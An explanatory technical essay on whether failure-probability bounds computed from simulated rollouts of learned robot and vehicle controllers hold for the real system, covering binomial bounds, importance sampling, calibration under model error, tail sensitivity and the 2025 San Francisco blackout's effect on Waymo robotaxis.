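# Do safety bounds estimated in simulation hold for the real system?

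## What does a safety bound from simulated runs actually say?

A learned controller is a program that steers a machine by rules it acquired in training, rather than by rules an engineer wrote, as in older controllers. Cars, drones and walking robots increasingly run on learned controllers, most of which are neural networks. The learned rules, called the policy, map what the machine senses to what it does. Nobody can tell from a large network's weights how often the machine will crash, so engineers let it run and count the crashes. Because crashing real machines is slow and expensive, they do most of the counting in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine and its surroundings would move.

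A rollout is one complete run of the policy, from a start state to a fixed end time. The simulator draws the start state, wind, ground friction and other conditions at random from distributions that its builders chose. A checking rule then labels the finished rollout either a failure or a success. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a test procedure for policies bought from outside vendors, counts a rollout as failed if it breaks the safety limit or misses its goal, because a policy can avoid every safety violation simply by ending each run at once.

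The failure probability is the chance that a rollout violates the safety requirement when its conditions are drawn from a stated distribution. It depends on both the policy and the distribution, so the same drone has different failure probabilities in a breeze and in a gale. A sampling-based bound is an upper limit on this probability, computed from randomly drawn rollouts and valid with a stated confidence. Engineers often call the limit and its confidence level together a certificate.

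A simple example is a drone that has to hold its position in gusty air. Each simulated rollout contains one gust, whose strength is drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve). The policy can handle every gust up to four standard deviations above the mean, but anything stronger flips the drone. The probability of a stronger gust is 3.2 in 100,000, so that is the drone's failure probability in simulation. The tester doesn't know this figure and has only the rollouts as evidence.

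### No failures in N runs

If the drone's failure probability is at least $e$, one rollout succeeds with probability at most $1-e$, and $N$ independent rollouts all succeed with probability at most $(1-e)^N$. This falls below 5% when $N$ is large enough. A tester who sees no failures in that many rollouts can declare the failure probability to be below $e$, because a policy that fails with probability $e$ or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time.

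The tester needs $\ln(0.05)/\ln(1-e)$ rollouts, rounded up, which is the smallest $N$ that satisfies $(1-e)^N \le 0.05$. That is 299 rollouts for a limit of 1%, 29,956 for 1 in 10,000, and about 3 million for 1 in a million. In each case the count is close to $3/e$, an approximation known as the rule of three. So if the drone completes 29,956 rollouts without a failure, the tester can certify with 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000 simulated flights. This bound is correct, since the drone's actual failure rate in simulation is a third of the limit.

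The number of runs needed rises sharply at the failure rates safety engineers want. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a threshold of 1 in 10,000 per item for robots that handle objects, which the drone's 29,956 runs would just reach. For aircraft it cites one in a billion per flight hour, which by the zero-failure formula would take about 3 billion simulated hours without a failure. Recent certificates for neural drone controllers allow much higher failure rates. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained a network that directly sets a quadrotor's four rotor thrusts. They certified in simulation, at 99% confidence, that it breaks its safety limits or falls below a performance floor in at most 1% of rollouts. By the same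 formula, a certificate of that strength takes 459 runs without a failure.

### When some runs fail

At 3.2 failures per 100,000 rollouts, the drone fails about 0.95 times on average in a batch of 29,956, and the chance of seeing no failures is only 39%. In the other 61% of cases, the tester needs a bound that allows for $k$ failures.

The usual choice is the exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It extends the reasoning above. For each candidate failure probability $q$, compute the chance of seeing $k$ failures or fewer in $N$ rollouts. The bound is the largest $q$ for which that chance is still at least $\delta$, where $\delta$ is the error rate the tester accepts (5% for 95% confidence):

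$$\bar q = \max\Big\{q : \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}q^{j}(1-q)^{N-j} \ge \delta\Big\}$$

With $k=0$ the sum shrinks to $(1-q)^N$ and the zero-failure formula comes back. Software usually computes the same number as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $N-k$. If the drone fails once in its 29,956 rollouts, the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.6 in 10,000. The run counts rise accordingly:

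| Limit to certify, at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

The tester has to fix $N$ before the runs start. Someone who plans 299 runs, sees a failure, and continues to 473 hoping for no more gives a bad policy two chances to pass, so its overall chance of passing can exceed 5%.

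The textbook interval, the observed failure rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, breaks down when no failures are observed, as often happens in safety testing. The estimated standard error is then also zero, so the interval implies that the policy never fails. GS and colleagues reject it for this reason. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derive the exact bound for robot policies and note that no other method can improve on it without adding randomness of its own.

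### Two layers of probability

The drone's certificate contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse, which Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) describe as two layers in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. The inner one, 1 in 10,000, bounds how often a new simulated rollout would fail. The outer one, 95%, is the share of repetitions of the whole procedure, each with a new random batch of rollouts, in which the computed bound would be true. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes a procedure from the intervals it produces. The 95% describes the procedure, and any single interval is either right or wrong.

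The drone example shows that the 95% confidence level can have little to do with the case at hand. The lowest bound that 29,956 rollouts can produce is 1 in 10,000, and the drone's simulated failure probability is below that, so the bound would be true every time the test was repeated. The 5% chance of a false bound applies to worse drones. A drone that failed slightly more often than 1 in 10,000 would still complete all 29,956 rollouts without a failure almost one time in twenty, and its certificate would then be false.

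Vincent and colleagues checked the outer layer by brute force. They took a four-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator, estimated its failure probability from 10,000 rollouts, and then computed the bound 1,000 separate times from fresh batches of 100 rollouts, with the error rate set at 20%. At least 80% of the bounds lay above the estimated failure probability, as the theorem requires. (The reference value came from the same simulator, so the test concerns the statistics alone.)

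Neither layer determines how much risk is acceptable. GS and colleagues set that separately as a reliability threshold, and pass a policy only if its upper bound falls below the threshold. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% makes the tester surer of the bound but doesn't make the drone any safer, and it requires about 50% more rollouts.

The confidence level also falls when the tester compares several policies and keeps the one with the lowest bound, because that bound is probably low partly by luck. With 20 equally good policies, each with a bound that holds exactly 95% of the time, the lowest bound is true only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). Vincent and colleagues correct for this by computing each of the $m$ policies' bounds at the stricter error rate $1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}$. For 20 drone policies and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the correction roughly doubles the number of clean rollouts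 each policy needs, to about 59,700. They tested it on 20 plans for a simulated robot hand turning over an egg of uncertain weight and friction. The corrected bound held at least 80% of the time, as intended, but the uncorrected bound did not.

A similar concern applies to any procedure that retrains a policy after each failed test and tests it again, as Curcio and colleagues do. They are careful to restart the verification from scratch after every change and to claim the guarantee only for the policy that finally passes, but each new attempt still gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck.

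### Tuning, tails and rare events

Sometimes a tester uses the rollouts to choose something as well as test it, such as the smallest safety margin around the drone that would have covered every simulated gust. A margin tuned on one batch fits that batch better than it will fit the next. The scenario approach, a branch of optimization theory, accounts for this overfitting. It takes a problem with one constraint for every possible condition, usually infinitely many, and keeps only $N$ constraints, drawn at random. The solution's violation probability is the chance that it breaks a newly drawn constraint. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) uses the approach's central theorem. If the problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is a global one) and has $d$ adjustable numbers, the violation probability exceeds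 $e$ with a chance of at most $\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}e^{i}(1-e)^{N-i}$. This is the Clopper-Pearson sum with $d-1$ in place of $k$. Each adjustable number after the first loosens the bound as much as one observed failure, and with a single number the formula is $(1-e)^N$ again. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) gives a version in which the tester may also discard $r$ samples as outliers, under conditions on how to pick them, and the sum then runs up to $r+d-1$. The theorem doesn't cover training a neural network, because the weights don't enter the problem in a convex way. Akella and colleagues leave the policy fixed and apply the theorem to one number, a limit on a performance score.

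A score holds more information than a yes-or-no label. Suppose each rollout is scored by how far the drone drifts from its position. The value-at-risk at level $\tau$ is the smallest distance that the drift stays within with probability at least $\tau$. To bound it, Vincent and colleagues sort the $N$ observed drifts and use the binomial distribution to choose one near the top of the list. For confidence $1-\delta$, the method needs at least $\ln\delta/\ln\tau$ rollouts. With $\tau = 0.9999$ and 95% confidence, that is again 29,956, and the bound is then the largest drift in the batch. Value-at-risk doesn't measure how bad the remaining 1 in 10,000 flights are, so among them a drift of three metres counts the same as one of three hundred. Conditional value-at-risk does measure this, by averaging the drift over the worst $1-\tau$ share of rollouts. According to the survey *Risk-Aware Robotics*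 (2024), measures of this second kind are more common in verification work. To bound them, the tester must know in advance some drift that no rollout can exceed, because any finite sample could miss a very rare and very large drift. Even with such a cap, the bound that Vincent and colleagues use falls below the cap only after about 15,000 rollouts for the worst 1% and about 150 million for the worst 1 in 10,000.

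Importance sampling is meant to reduce the waste in plain sampling, where nearly every rollout succeeds. The tester draws conditions from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the change by weighting each failure by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. In the drone example, the tester can shift the bell curve so that it centres on a gust of four standard deviations. Half of all rollouts then fail, and a failure right at the threshold has a weight of about 1/3,000. The weighted failures, averaged over all rollouts, still come to 3.2 in 100,000, but the tester can estimate this rate to within about 10% (one standard error) from some 450 rollouts, compared with about 3.2 million for plain sampling.

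That saving assumes the tester knows where the failures are, but a guarantee has to hold even if the tester is wrong. Dietrich and colleagues keep part of the sampling on the original distribution, which caps the weights, and prove a bound that holds for any finite number of rollouts. At 95% confidence, one term of their bound is at least $8.6/N$, while the whole zero-failure bound is roughly $3/N$. Certifying the drone at 1 in 10,000 this way would take more than 86,000 rollouts, nearly three times the plain count. The extra term covers the possibility that the policy also fails somewhere nobody thought to look. The method does help a little in their own test cases, which fail in about 1% of rollouts. For a simulated quadrotor with a failure probability near 1.37%, a million rollouts gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from the binomial method. Long rollouts are also a problem if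 the wind changes at every time step, because the weight of a rollout is then the product of the weights of all its steps. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, caution that such products can become very large. When that happens, a few rollouts dominate the estimate.

### What the bounds take for granted

To compute the basic bound, the tester only needs to run the policy and label each result, which is why these methods suit neural networks so well. The alternative is to analyze the network's weights. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) does this, but the rocket-landing controller it uses to show that the method handles high-dimensional networks has only five hidden layers of 20 neurons each. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety*, He and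 colleagues argue that proofs covering every possible situation become too slow or too cautious to be useful for the large models in modern cars and robots. A sampling-based bound needs the same 29,956 rollouts for a policy with a billion weights as for one with a hundred, though each rollout may take longer. The vendor can also keep the weights secret, and GS and colleagues designed their procedure for that situation.

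The bound depends on where the rollouts come from. Vincent and colleagues state two assumptions. The first is that the simulator "exactly represents the stochastic dynamics encountered during execution" and also captures the engineer's uncertainty about start states and physical parameters. The second is that rollouts are independent and all come from the same distribution. They add that neither assumption will ever hold exactly in practice.

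The tester largely controls whether the second assumption holds. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before every run and draw a new start state and all new sensor and motor noise, so that nothing carries over from one run to the next. If a programming error reuses the same random numbers, the tester can find it by inspecting the code and then fix it.

The calculation contains no such check for the first assumption. The exact bound depends only on the number of rollouts, the number of failures and the error rate the tester accepts, none of which comes from the physical drone. If the real wind were twice as gusty as the simulated wind, the same 29,956 rollouts would still produce no failures, and the tester would write the same certificate. Extra rollouts don't help, because they only bring the bound closer to 3.2 in 100,000, the failure probability of the simulated drone. Importance sampling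 has the same limit, because its weights restore the simulator's distribution, not the real world's. In their notation, He and colleagues distinguish the real failure rate, an average over the real machine in its real surroundings, from the simulated rate, an average over estimates of both. They warn that the simulated rate may understate the risk.

The confidence level does not account for differences between the simulator and the real system. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that the 95% describes how often such intervals would contain the truth "if all the assumptions used to compute the intervals were correct". For simulated runs, it covers only the random variation among runs of that simulator. Vincent and colleagues show how to widen the bound for a gap of known size between simulator and reality, but that size must come from a source other than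 the simulated rollouts.

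## In what ways does a simulator differ from the real system, and what does it leave out?

A failure rate from simulation can differ from the real one for two separate reasons. Let $\hat p$ be the share of $N$ rollouts that failed, $p_{\text{sim}}$ the failure probability of the simulated drone, and $p_{\text{real}}$ that of the physical drone. Then

$$p_{\text{real}}-\hat p=(p_{\text{sim}}-\hat p)+(p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{sim}})$$

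The term $p_{\text{sim}}-\hat p$ is the sampling error, which comes from random sampling and shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of rollouts. The term $p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{sim}}$ is the model error, which doesn't depend on $N$, so running more rollouts can't reduce it.

Extra rollouts can make a certificate less trustworthy. Suppose the physical drone fails in 20 of 100,000 flights, about six times the simulated rate of 3.2 in 100,000. The table shows the 95% bound a tester would typically compute from each of three batch sizes, and how often such a bound would be true of the physical drone.

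| Simulated rollouts | Median bound | True of the simulated drone | True of the physical drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10 in 10,000 | always | always |
| 30,000 | 1.6 in 10,000 | always | 25% of the time |
| 300,000 | 0.52 in 10,000 | 96% of the time | practically never |

With 3,000 rollouts, the bound is loose enough to cover the model error by accident. With 300,000, it is close to the simulated drone's value and almost certainly false for the physical one, although the tester would still write 95% on the certificate. Vincent and colleagues note that the more precisely a bound estimates the simulated value, the more sensitive it is to a shift between simulator and reality. They widen the precise bound by an explicit allowance instead of using a cruder one.

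### Where the gap comes from

The sim-to-real gap is any difference between the simulator and the physical system that changes the distribution of outcomes. Much of it is model mismatch, an error in something the simulator does represent. The simplest mismatch is a wrong parameter. If a simulated drone has a mass of 1.0 kg but the real one carries a heavier battery and has a mass of 1.1 kg, the real drone has less spare thrust when a gust hits than the simulated one. Engineers can often find such an error by weighing the drone.

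Wrong equations are harder to fix, because no parameter value makes them right. Gears have backlash, a little play between the teeth, so a motor that reverses turns freely for a moment before the joint follows. A simulator with rigid gears has no parameter for that play. Simulators can also leave out delay. If a camera image takes 50 milliseconds to reach the policy, a drone flying at 10 metres per second has moved half a metre in that time. Contact is also difficult to model, and simulators often replace the hard collision of a foot with the floor by something like a stiff spring. The *Discussion* page in the manual for mogp-emulator, a statistical software package, also attributes the mismatch to approximations in solving the equations and to features that the builders don't know they should include.

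A simulator can model the physics correctly and still produce the wrong sensor data. A low sun or a raindrop on the lens changes the camera images a driving policy receives, so the policy may steer differently on the real road than in simulation, even if the simulator reproduces the road itself perfectly.

A simulator can also model every situation accurately but simulate some too often and others too rarely. Suppose a driverless car fails on 1 in 1,000 wet trips and 1 in 100,000 dry ones. If 5% of simulated trips are wet, its simulated failure probability is about 6 in 100,000. In a city where 20% of trips are wet, the real probability is about 21 in 100,000.

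Simulators commonly draw sensor noise independently at every time step, so the errors largely cancel, but a real sensor can have a constant offset that accumulates. Suppose a drone estimates its position by adding up velocity readings, 100 per second for ten seconds, each with a typical error of 0.1 metres per second. If the 1,000 errors are independent, the position estimate drifts by about 3 centimetres. If the sensor has a constant offset of the same size, the estimate drifts by 1 metre. Comparing only the typical error per reading would not reveal this difference.

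Finally, the physical system changes after its builders measure it. Propellers chip and batteries age, so a simulator that matched the drone in March may no longer match it in September.

### Calibration with the wrong equations

Engineers usually try to reduce the difference between a simulator and the real system by calibration. They run the physical system, then adjust the simulator's parameters until its output matches the measurements. If the simulator's equations are wrong, this adjustment distorts the parameters to compensate for the error.

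O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, demonstrates this with a machine that turns effort $x$ into work $y$. The simulator uses $y=\beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency at very low effort and has a true value of 0.65. The physical machine loses some work to friction and follows $y=0.65x/(1+0.05x)$, so it does about 5% less work than $0.65x$ at an effort of 1 and 23% less at an effort of 6. Fitting $\beta$ to 11 measurements at efforts between 2 and 6 gives 0.533, with a standard error of 0.023. As with the rollouts, more data shrinks the standard error but does not correct the estimate. With 91 measurements, the estimate is 0.528 and the standard error is 0.007, so the true value is 17 standard errors away instead of 5. Infinitely many measurements would give 0.529.

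The error can also affect a quantity that matters for safety. In O'Hagan's other example, an object heats up in a warm medium and then cools, and the simulator's formula for the cooling is slightly wrong. After calibration on 91 measurements that span the peak, the simulator estimates a peak temperature of 11.85, with a standard error of 0.08, but the real peak is 12.17. If the safety limit were 12, the estimate would be nearly two standard errors below the limit, yet the real object would exceed it.

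In 2001 the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method that allows for wrong equations. In O'Hagan's notation, it treats each measurement as

$$z_i=\eta(x_i,\theta)+\delta(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\eta(x_i,\theta)$ is the simulator's output under conditions $x_i$ with parameters $\theta$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement noise. The new term $\delta$ is the model discrepancy, the difference between the simulator and reality that remains even with the right parameters. Its shape isn't known in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan describe it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, and estimate $\delta$ and $\theta$ together. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) calls their approach perhaps the most widely cited explicit treatment of model error.

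Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, tried the method on the simple machine. The method corrected the predictions within the range of the measurements, and more data improved them further. The estimate of $\beta$ became much less certain, which is better than false certainty, but it still missed 0.65. Measurements at efforts up to 4 also didn't help to predict the work at an effort of 6. These problems arise because, for any value of $\beta$, some curve $\delta$ makes the sum match reality exactly, so the data cannot separate the two. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) confirms that the initial assumptions about $\delta$ can affect the parameter estimates however much data is collected. In a worked example in *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026), adding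 a discrepancy term also made the fitted parameter less certain. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only by adding realistic knowledge of friction, namely that the losses are zero at zero effort and increase from there.

This limits what calibration can do for a safety bound. Engineers calibrate a drone mostly on flights in ordinary wind to avoid losing drones, but the example drone fails only in gusts more than four standard deviations above the mean. Predicting those failures requires extrapolation, like predicting the machine's work at an effort of 6. O'Hagan warns that far from the data, a generic discrepancy term contains no information, so the prediction is the simulator's own.

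### What measurement can and cannot repair

When a simulator's equations are right, a few measurements of the real system can greatly improve how well a policy transfers. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) used one simulated pendulum as a stand-in for a physical robot and trained policies in a copy with adjustable parameters. The stand-in had a mass of 2.0 and a rod length of 1.5, while the copy started with 1.0 for both. Policies trained at the starting values scored −771 on the stand-in, where scores closer to zero are better. Ten measurement runs raised the score to −344, and forty more hardly improved it. Policies trained without measurements, on a wide range of masses and lengths that included the true values, scored only −749.

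Rizvi and Tomar stress that the result covers a favourable case. The two pendulums obeyed identical equations and only two parameters were unknown, so the experiment had no errors from backlash, delay or contact. Rizvi and Tomar think such errors dominate on physical robots, though they didn't test this. Their score is also an average over ordinary episodes. After 50 runs the parameter estimates were still off by 0.64 on average, compared with 1.12 before any measurement. That was accurate enough for the average score, but the remaining error could matter a great deal for a failure that happens once in 10,000 flights.

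As the real system drifts, a tester can try to keep the simulator current by recalibrating it on data from the deployed policy. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, explain why this can fail. The policy's data contain outcomes only for the actions it takes, just as a shop that stocks ten units and sells out learns that ten sold, but not whether fifteen would have. If each action has its own separate estimate, the recalibrated simulator keeps its old value for every action the policy avoids, even after the true value has changed. Parikh and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the time the system runs. They also prove that nobody can detect a change from the collected data if it affects only situations and actions that never occur in them. For example, a drone policy that never brakes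 hard would produce no evidence on whether the drone's worn propellers still allow hard braking.

A simulator can be recalibrated on the policy's own data or on data from deliberately trying the actions the policy avoids, which sacrifices some reward each time. In a simulated fleet of vending machines with expensive stocking mistakes, using the policy's own data did best when a hidden shift in demand affected few machines. Deliberate experiments did best in most scenarios when the shift affected many. This evidence is theoretical and simulated, and it concerns total reward, not safety failures. The theory also assumes that the simulator matched the real system exactly in the past, which a robot simulator never does.

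### Conditions the simulator never produces

Besides mismatch there are unmodelled disturbances, influences on the real system that the simulator does not represent at all. Let $w$ be the share of real flights that meet such a disturbance, $p_{\text{new}}$ the failure probability on those flights, and $p_{\text{old}}$ the failure probability on all others. The real failure probability is a mixture of the two:

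$$p_{\text{real}}=(1-w)\,p_{\text{old}}+w\,p_{\text{new}}\;\ge\; w\,p_{\text{new}}$$

If one flight in 1,000 meets a condition absent from the simulator, such as a bird attack, and half of those flights fail, the real failure probability is at least 5 in 10,000, even for a policy that never failed in simulation. If the simulator is exact for all other flights, the example drone's total failure probability is about 5.3 in 10,000, which is 17 times its simulated rate and more than five times the certified limit. Simulating 3 million flights instead of 30,000 would not change this figure, because none of the simulated flights would include a bird attack.

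Reweighting, the correction behind importance sampling, can fix wrong proportions. In the driverless-car example, the tester would give each wet trip a weight of 4 (the real share of wet trips, 20%, divided by the simulated share, 5%) and each dry trip a weight of about 0.84, and would recover the real rate of 21 in 100,000. This requires knowing the real share of wet trips and having some simulated wet trips to weight, so reweighting can't correct for a condition to which the simulator assigns zero probability.

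Even ordinary events can have zero probability in a simulator. In their egg-turning test, Vincent and colleagues drew the egg's density from between 700 and 1,200 kilograms per cubic metre, so an egg of 1,300 could never appear. Rizvi and Tomar found the same flaw in part of their experiment. Without measurements, their widest band around the assumed pendulum mass ended at 1.5, below the true mass of 2.0.

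### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. Cars waited in the road, and Waymo eventually suspended the service.

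The city's transport agency set out the consequences in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator. By Waymo's own count, 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area, and they stood still for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. Some 96% of these stoppages ended without anyone having to fetch the car. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews. (SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a later hearing, speaks of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to mistake stoppages for vehicles.)

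Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. His view fits Waymo's testimony at the hearing, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, that the cars coped early in the blackout and the trouble grew as requests piled up in the evening. If remote staff can answer 60 requests an hour, waits stay short when 50 arrive each hour, but when 70 arrive, the queue grows by ten every hour until the blackout ends.

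A simulator that runs one car at a time, with a remote worker who always answers promptly, contains no such queue. Its rollouts are independent, whereas during the blackout hundreds of cars shared one disturbance and one pool of staff. Waymo did not state in its account whether it had simulated a citywide blackout, so the incident doesn't show that its simulator lacked one. The same caution applies to two events in November 2026. Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*), and California ordered its cars off the freeways after encounters with construction zones (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). Floods and roadworks are familiar, so a simulator might well include them, but it could still get the water, the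 sensor readings or the frequencies wrong.

### Why learned policies make matters worse

Training rewards a policy for its score in the simulator, which is its real performance plus the simulator's error. Training therefore favours policies whose performance the simulator greatly overestimates. Suppose a simulator gives a walking robot slightly too much grip when its feet slide. This doesn't affect a controller that an engineer wrote to avoid sliding. But if sliding is fast in the simulator, training may produce a gait that depends entirely on grip the physical floor doesn't provide. Rizvi and Tomar name this exploitation of modelling errors as a central difficulty in moving policies to hardware, although their pendulum study doesn't measure it.

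Choosing among policies by their simulated failure rates has a similar effect, even without training. Suppose 20 policies each fail in 10 of 10,000 real flights, but simulator errors give them simulated rates ranging from 5 to 20 per 10,000. Even with unlimited rollouts, a tester who picks the policy with the lowest simulated rate will certify it at 5 failures per 10,000, half its real rate.

Luck in the draw of rollouts is a separate problem, which Vincent and colleagues correct for by using a stricter error rate when there are multiple policies. They size the correction for the worst case, in which all the policies are equally good. No correction would be necessary if the policies' scores fell in ranges that didn't overlap, but a tester who assumes nothing about the scores can't count on that. If the tester reuses the same random conditions for every policy, the bounds are no longer independent,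 and the error rate for each of $m$ policies must be slightly stricter still, at $\delta/m$.

The correction for comparing many policies accounts for the chance that the chosen policy scored well by luck, but not for the chance that it exploited an error in the simulator. The correction depends only on the number of policies and the error rate, and it assumes that each bound was already valid for the system it is applied to. Retesting the chosen policy on new simulated rollouts has the same limit. It removes the effect of luck, because those rollouts played no part in the choice. But if the simulated floor has too much grip, a policy that relies on that grip can still look safer than it is.

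## How far can a small modelling error move the probability of a rare failure?

The example drone flips only in gusts more than four standard deviations above the mean, so it fails in 3.2 of 100,000 simulated flights. Suppose the simulator has the right mean, but the standard deviation of the real wind is 10% larger than the simulated one. The critical gust is then only 4/1.1, or 3.64, real standard deviations above the mean, and the drone fails in about 14 of 100,000 flights. If the real standard deviation is 20% larger, it fails in about 43. Both figures exceed the certified limit of 1 in 10,000, which the drone reaches when the real standard deviation is just 7.6% larger.

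The same error matters less for common failures and more for rarer ones:

| Failure probability in simulation | Real wind 10% more variable | Real wind 20% more variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.7 in 100 | 2.6 in 100 |
| 3.2 in 100,000 | 14 in 100,000 | 43 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 7.8 in a million | 37 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 25 in a billion | 290 in a billion |

The height of a normal curve at $z$ standard deviations from the mean is proportional to $e^{-z^2/2}$. Increasing the standard deviation by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the probability beyond that same point by roughly $e^{\varepsilon z^2}$. Because the exponent grows with the square of $z$, the simulated failure probability is very sensitive to modelling error when a policy fails only far out in the tail.

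An error in modelling the drone has a similar effect. If a heavier battery lowers the strongest gust the drone can handle from 4 to 3.6 standard deviations, the drone fails in 16 of 100,000 flights. By contrast, in wind 10% less variable than simulated, it fails in only 0.44 of 100,000. A tester who thinks the real wind is equally likely to be 10% more or 10% less variable than simulated should still expect 7.1 failures in 100,000 flights, the average of 14 and 0.44, which is more than twice the simulated figure.

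### The wrong shape

A simulator can have the right mean and standard deviation and still have the wrong tail. The Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. Scaled to the same standard deviation, it gives these probabilities:

| Gust above the mean by more than | Normal | Student t |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.59% |
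| 4 standard deviations | 0.0032% | 0.18% |

The curves are nearly equal at two standard deviations but differ by a factor of 56 at four. The drone fails about 1.8 times in 1,000 flights in such wind.

Real wind can depart from the normal curve in this way. *Statistical analysis of wind speed fluctuation and increments* (2008) found that over short periods, wind speed varies around its mean roughly as a normal curve, with a standard deviation proportional to the mean. So if the mean wind is 10% stronger than forecast, its spread is also 10% larger. Over longer periods the mean changes, and the record becomes a mixture of narrow and wide normal curves, which has heavier tails than any single one. *Is the Weibull distribution really suited for wind statistics modeling* (2012) attributes the heavy tails in its wind data to such a mixture. The Student t distribution is also a mixture of this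 kind.

*On the statistics of wind gusts* found that extreme changes in wind speed over a short interval were about a million times as frequent as a normal curve with the same standard deviation would predict. In laboratory turbulence, the distribution of these changes approaches a normal curve as the interval gets longer, but *Small and Large Scale Fluctuations in Atmospheric Wind Speeds* found that it keeps its heavy tails in the atmosphere. A simulator that draws gusts from a normal curve probably makes violent ones too rare, although the gust strength in the example is a different quantity from a change in speed.

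### Total variation distance

To carry a bound over to reality, a tester could try to measure how far the simulated distribution is from the real one. The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Failure is one such event, so

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + d_{\text{TV}}$$

For the 10% error in the wind, the distance is 0.046. The event whose simulated and real probabilities differ most is a gust more than 1.05 simulated standard deviations from the mean in either direction, which occurs in 29.5% of simulated flights and 34.1% of real ones. The inequality therefore allows a real failure probability of up to 4.6%, about 330 times the actual 14 in 100,000. Nearly all of the distance comes from everyday gusts that the drone handles easily, but the inequality has to hold even if all of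 it comes from failures.

If the distance between the simulation and the real system equals the simulated failure probability, the bound on the real failure probability doubles. A much larger distance makes the bound useless. To keep the bound for the example drone below 1 in 10,000, the distance must be less than 6.8 in 100,000, which requires the simulated standard deviation to match the real one to within about 0.014%.

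The distance alone can't give a sharper inequality, because the worst case can occur. Suppose a simulator is exact except that it omits bird attacks, which happen on one real flight in 1,000 and always cause a crash. The distance is then 0.001, and the real failure probability is almost exactly 0.001 higher than the simulated one.

### Errors that add up over a flight

A rollout consists of many time steps, and the simulator can be slightly wrong at each one. Suppose that from any given state, the simulated and real distributions of the next state differ by at most 0.001 in total variation. It's then possible to pair a simulated drone with a real one so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 0.999. They stay together for $T$ steps with probability at least $0.999^T$, so the distance between whole rollouts is at most

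$$1-(1-0.001)^T$$

This bound is 0.18 for 200 steps and 0.63 for 1,000. Lobel and Parr (2024) prove the corresponding result for the state reached after $T$ steps in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. If that state records whether the drone has already failed, the result covers failures at any point in the flight. To keep the bound below 6.8 in 100,000 over 200 steps, the simulator could be off by at most about 3.4 in 10 million per step.

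Even keeping the distance to 0.001 per step requires a very accurate simulator. If random disturbances move the drone by about 1 centimetre per step, a constant offset of 0.025 millimetres in the simulated position is enough to give a distance of 0.001. With less randomness, the same offset gives a larger distance, and if neither system has any randomness, any offset gives a distance of 1.

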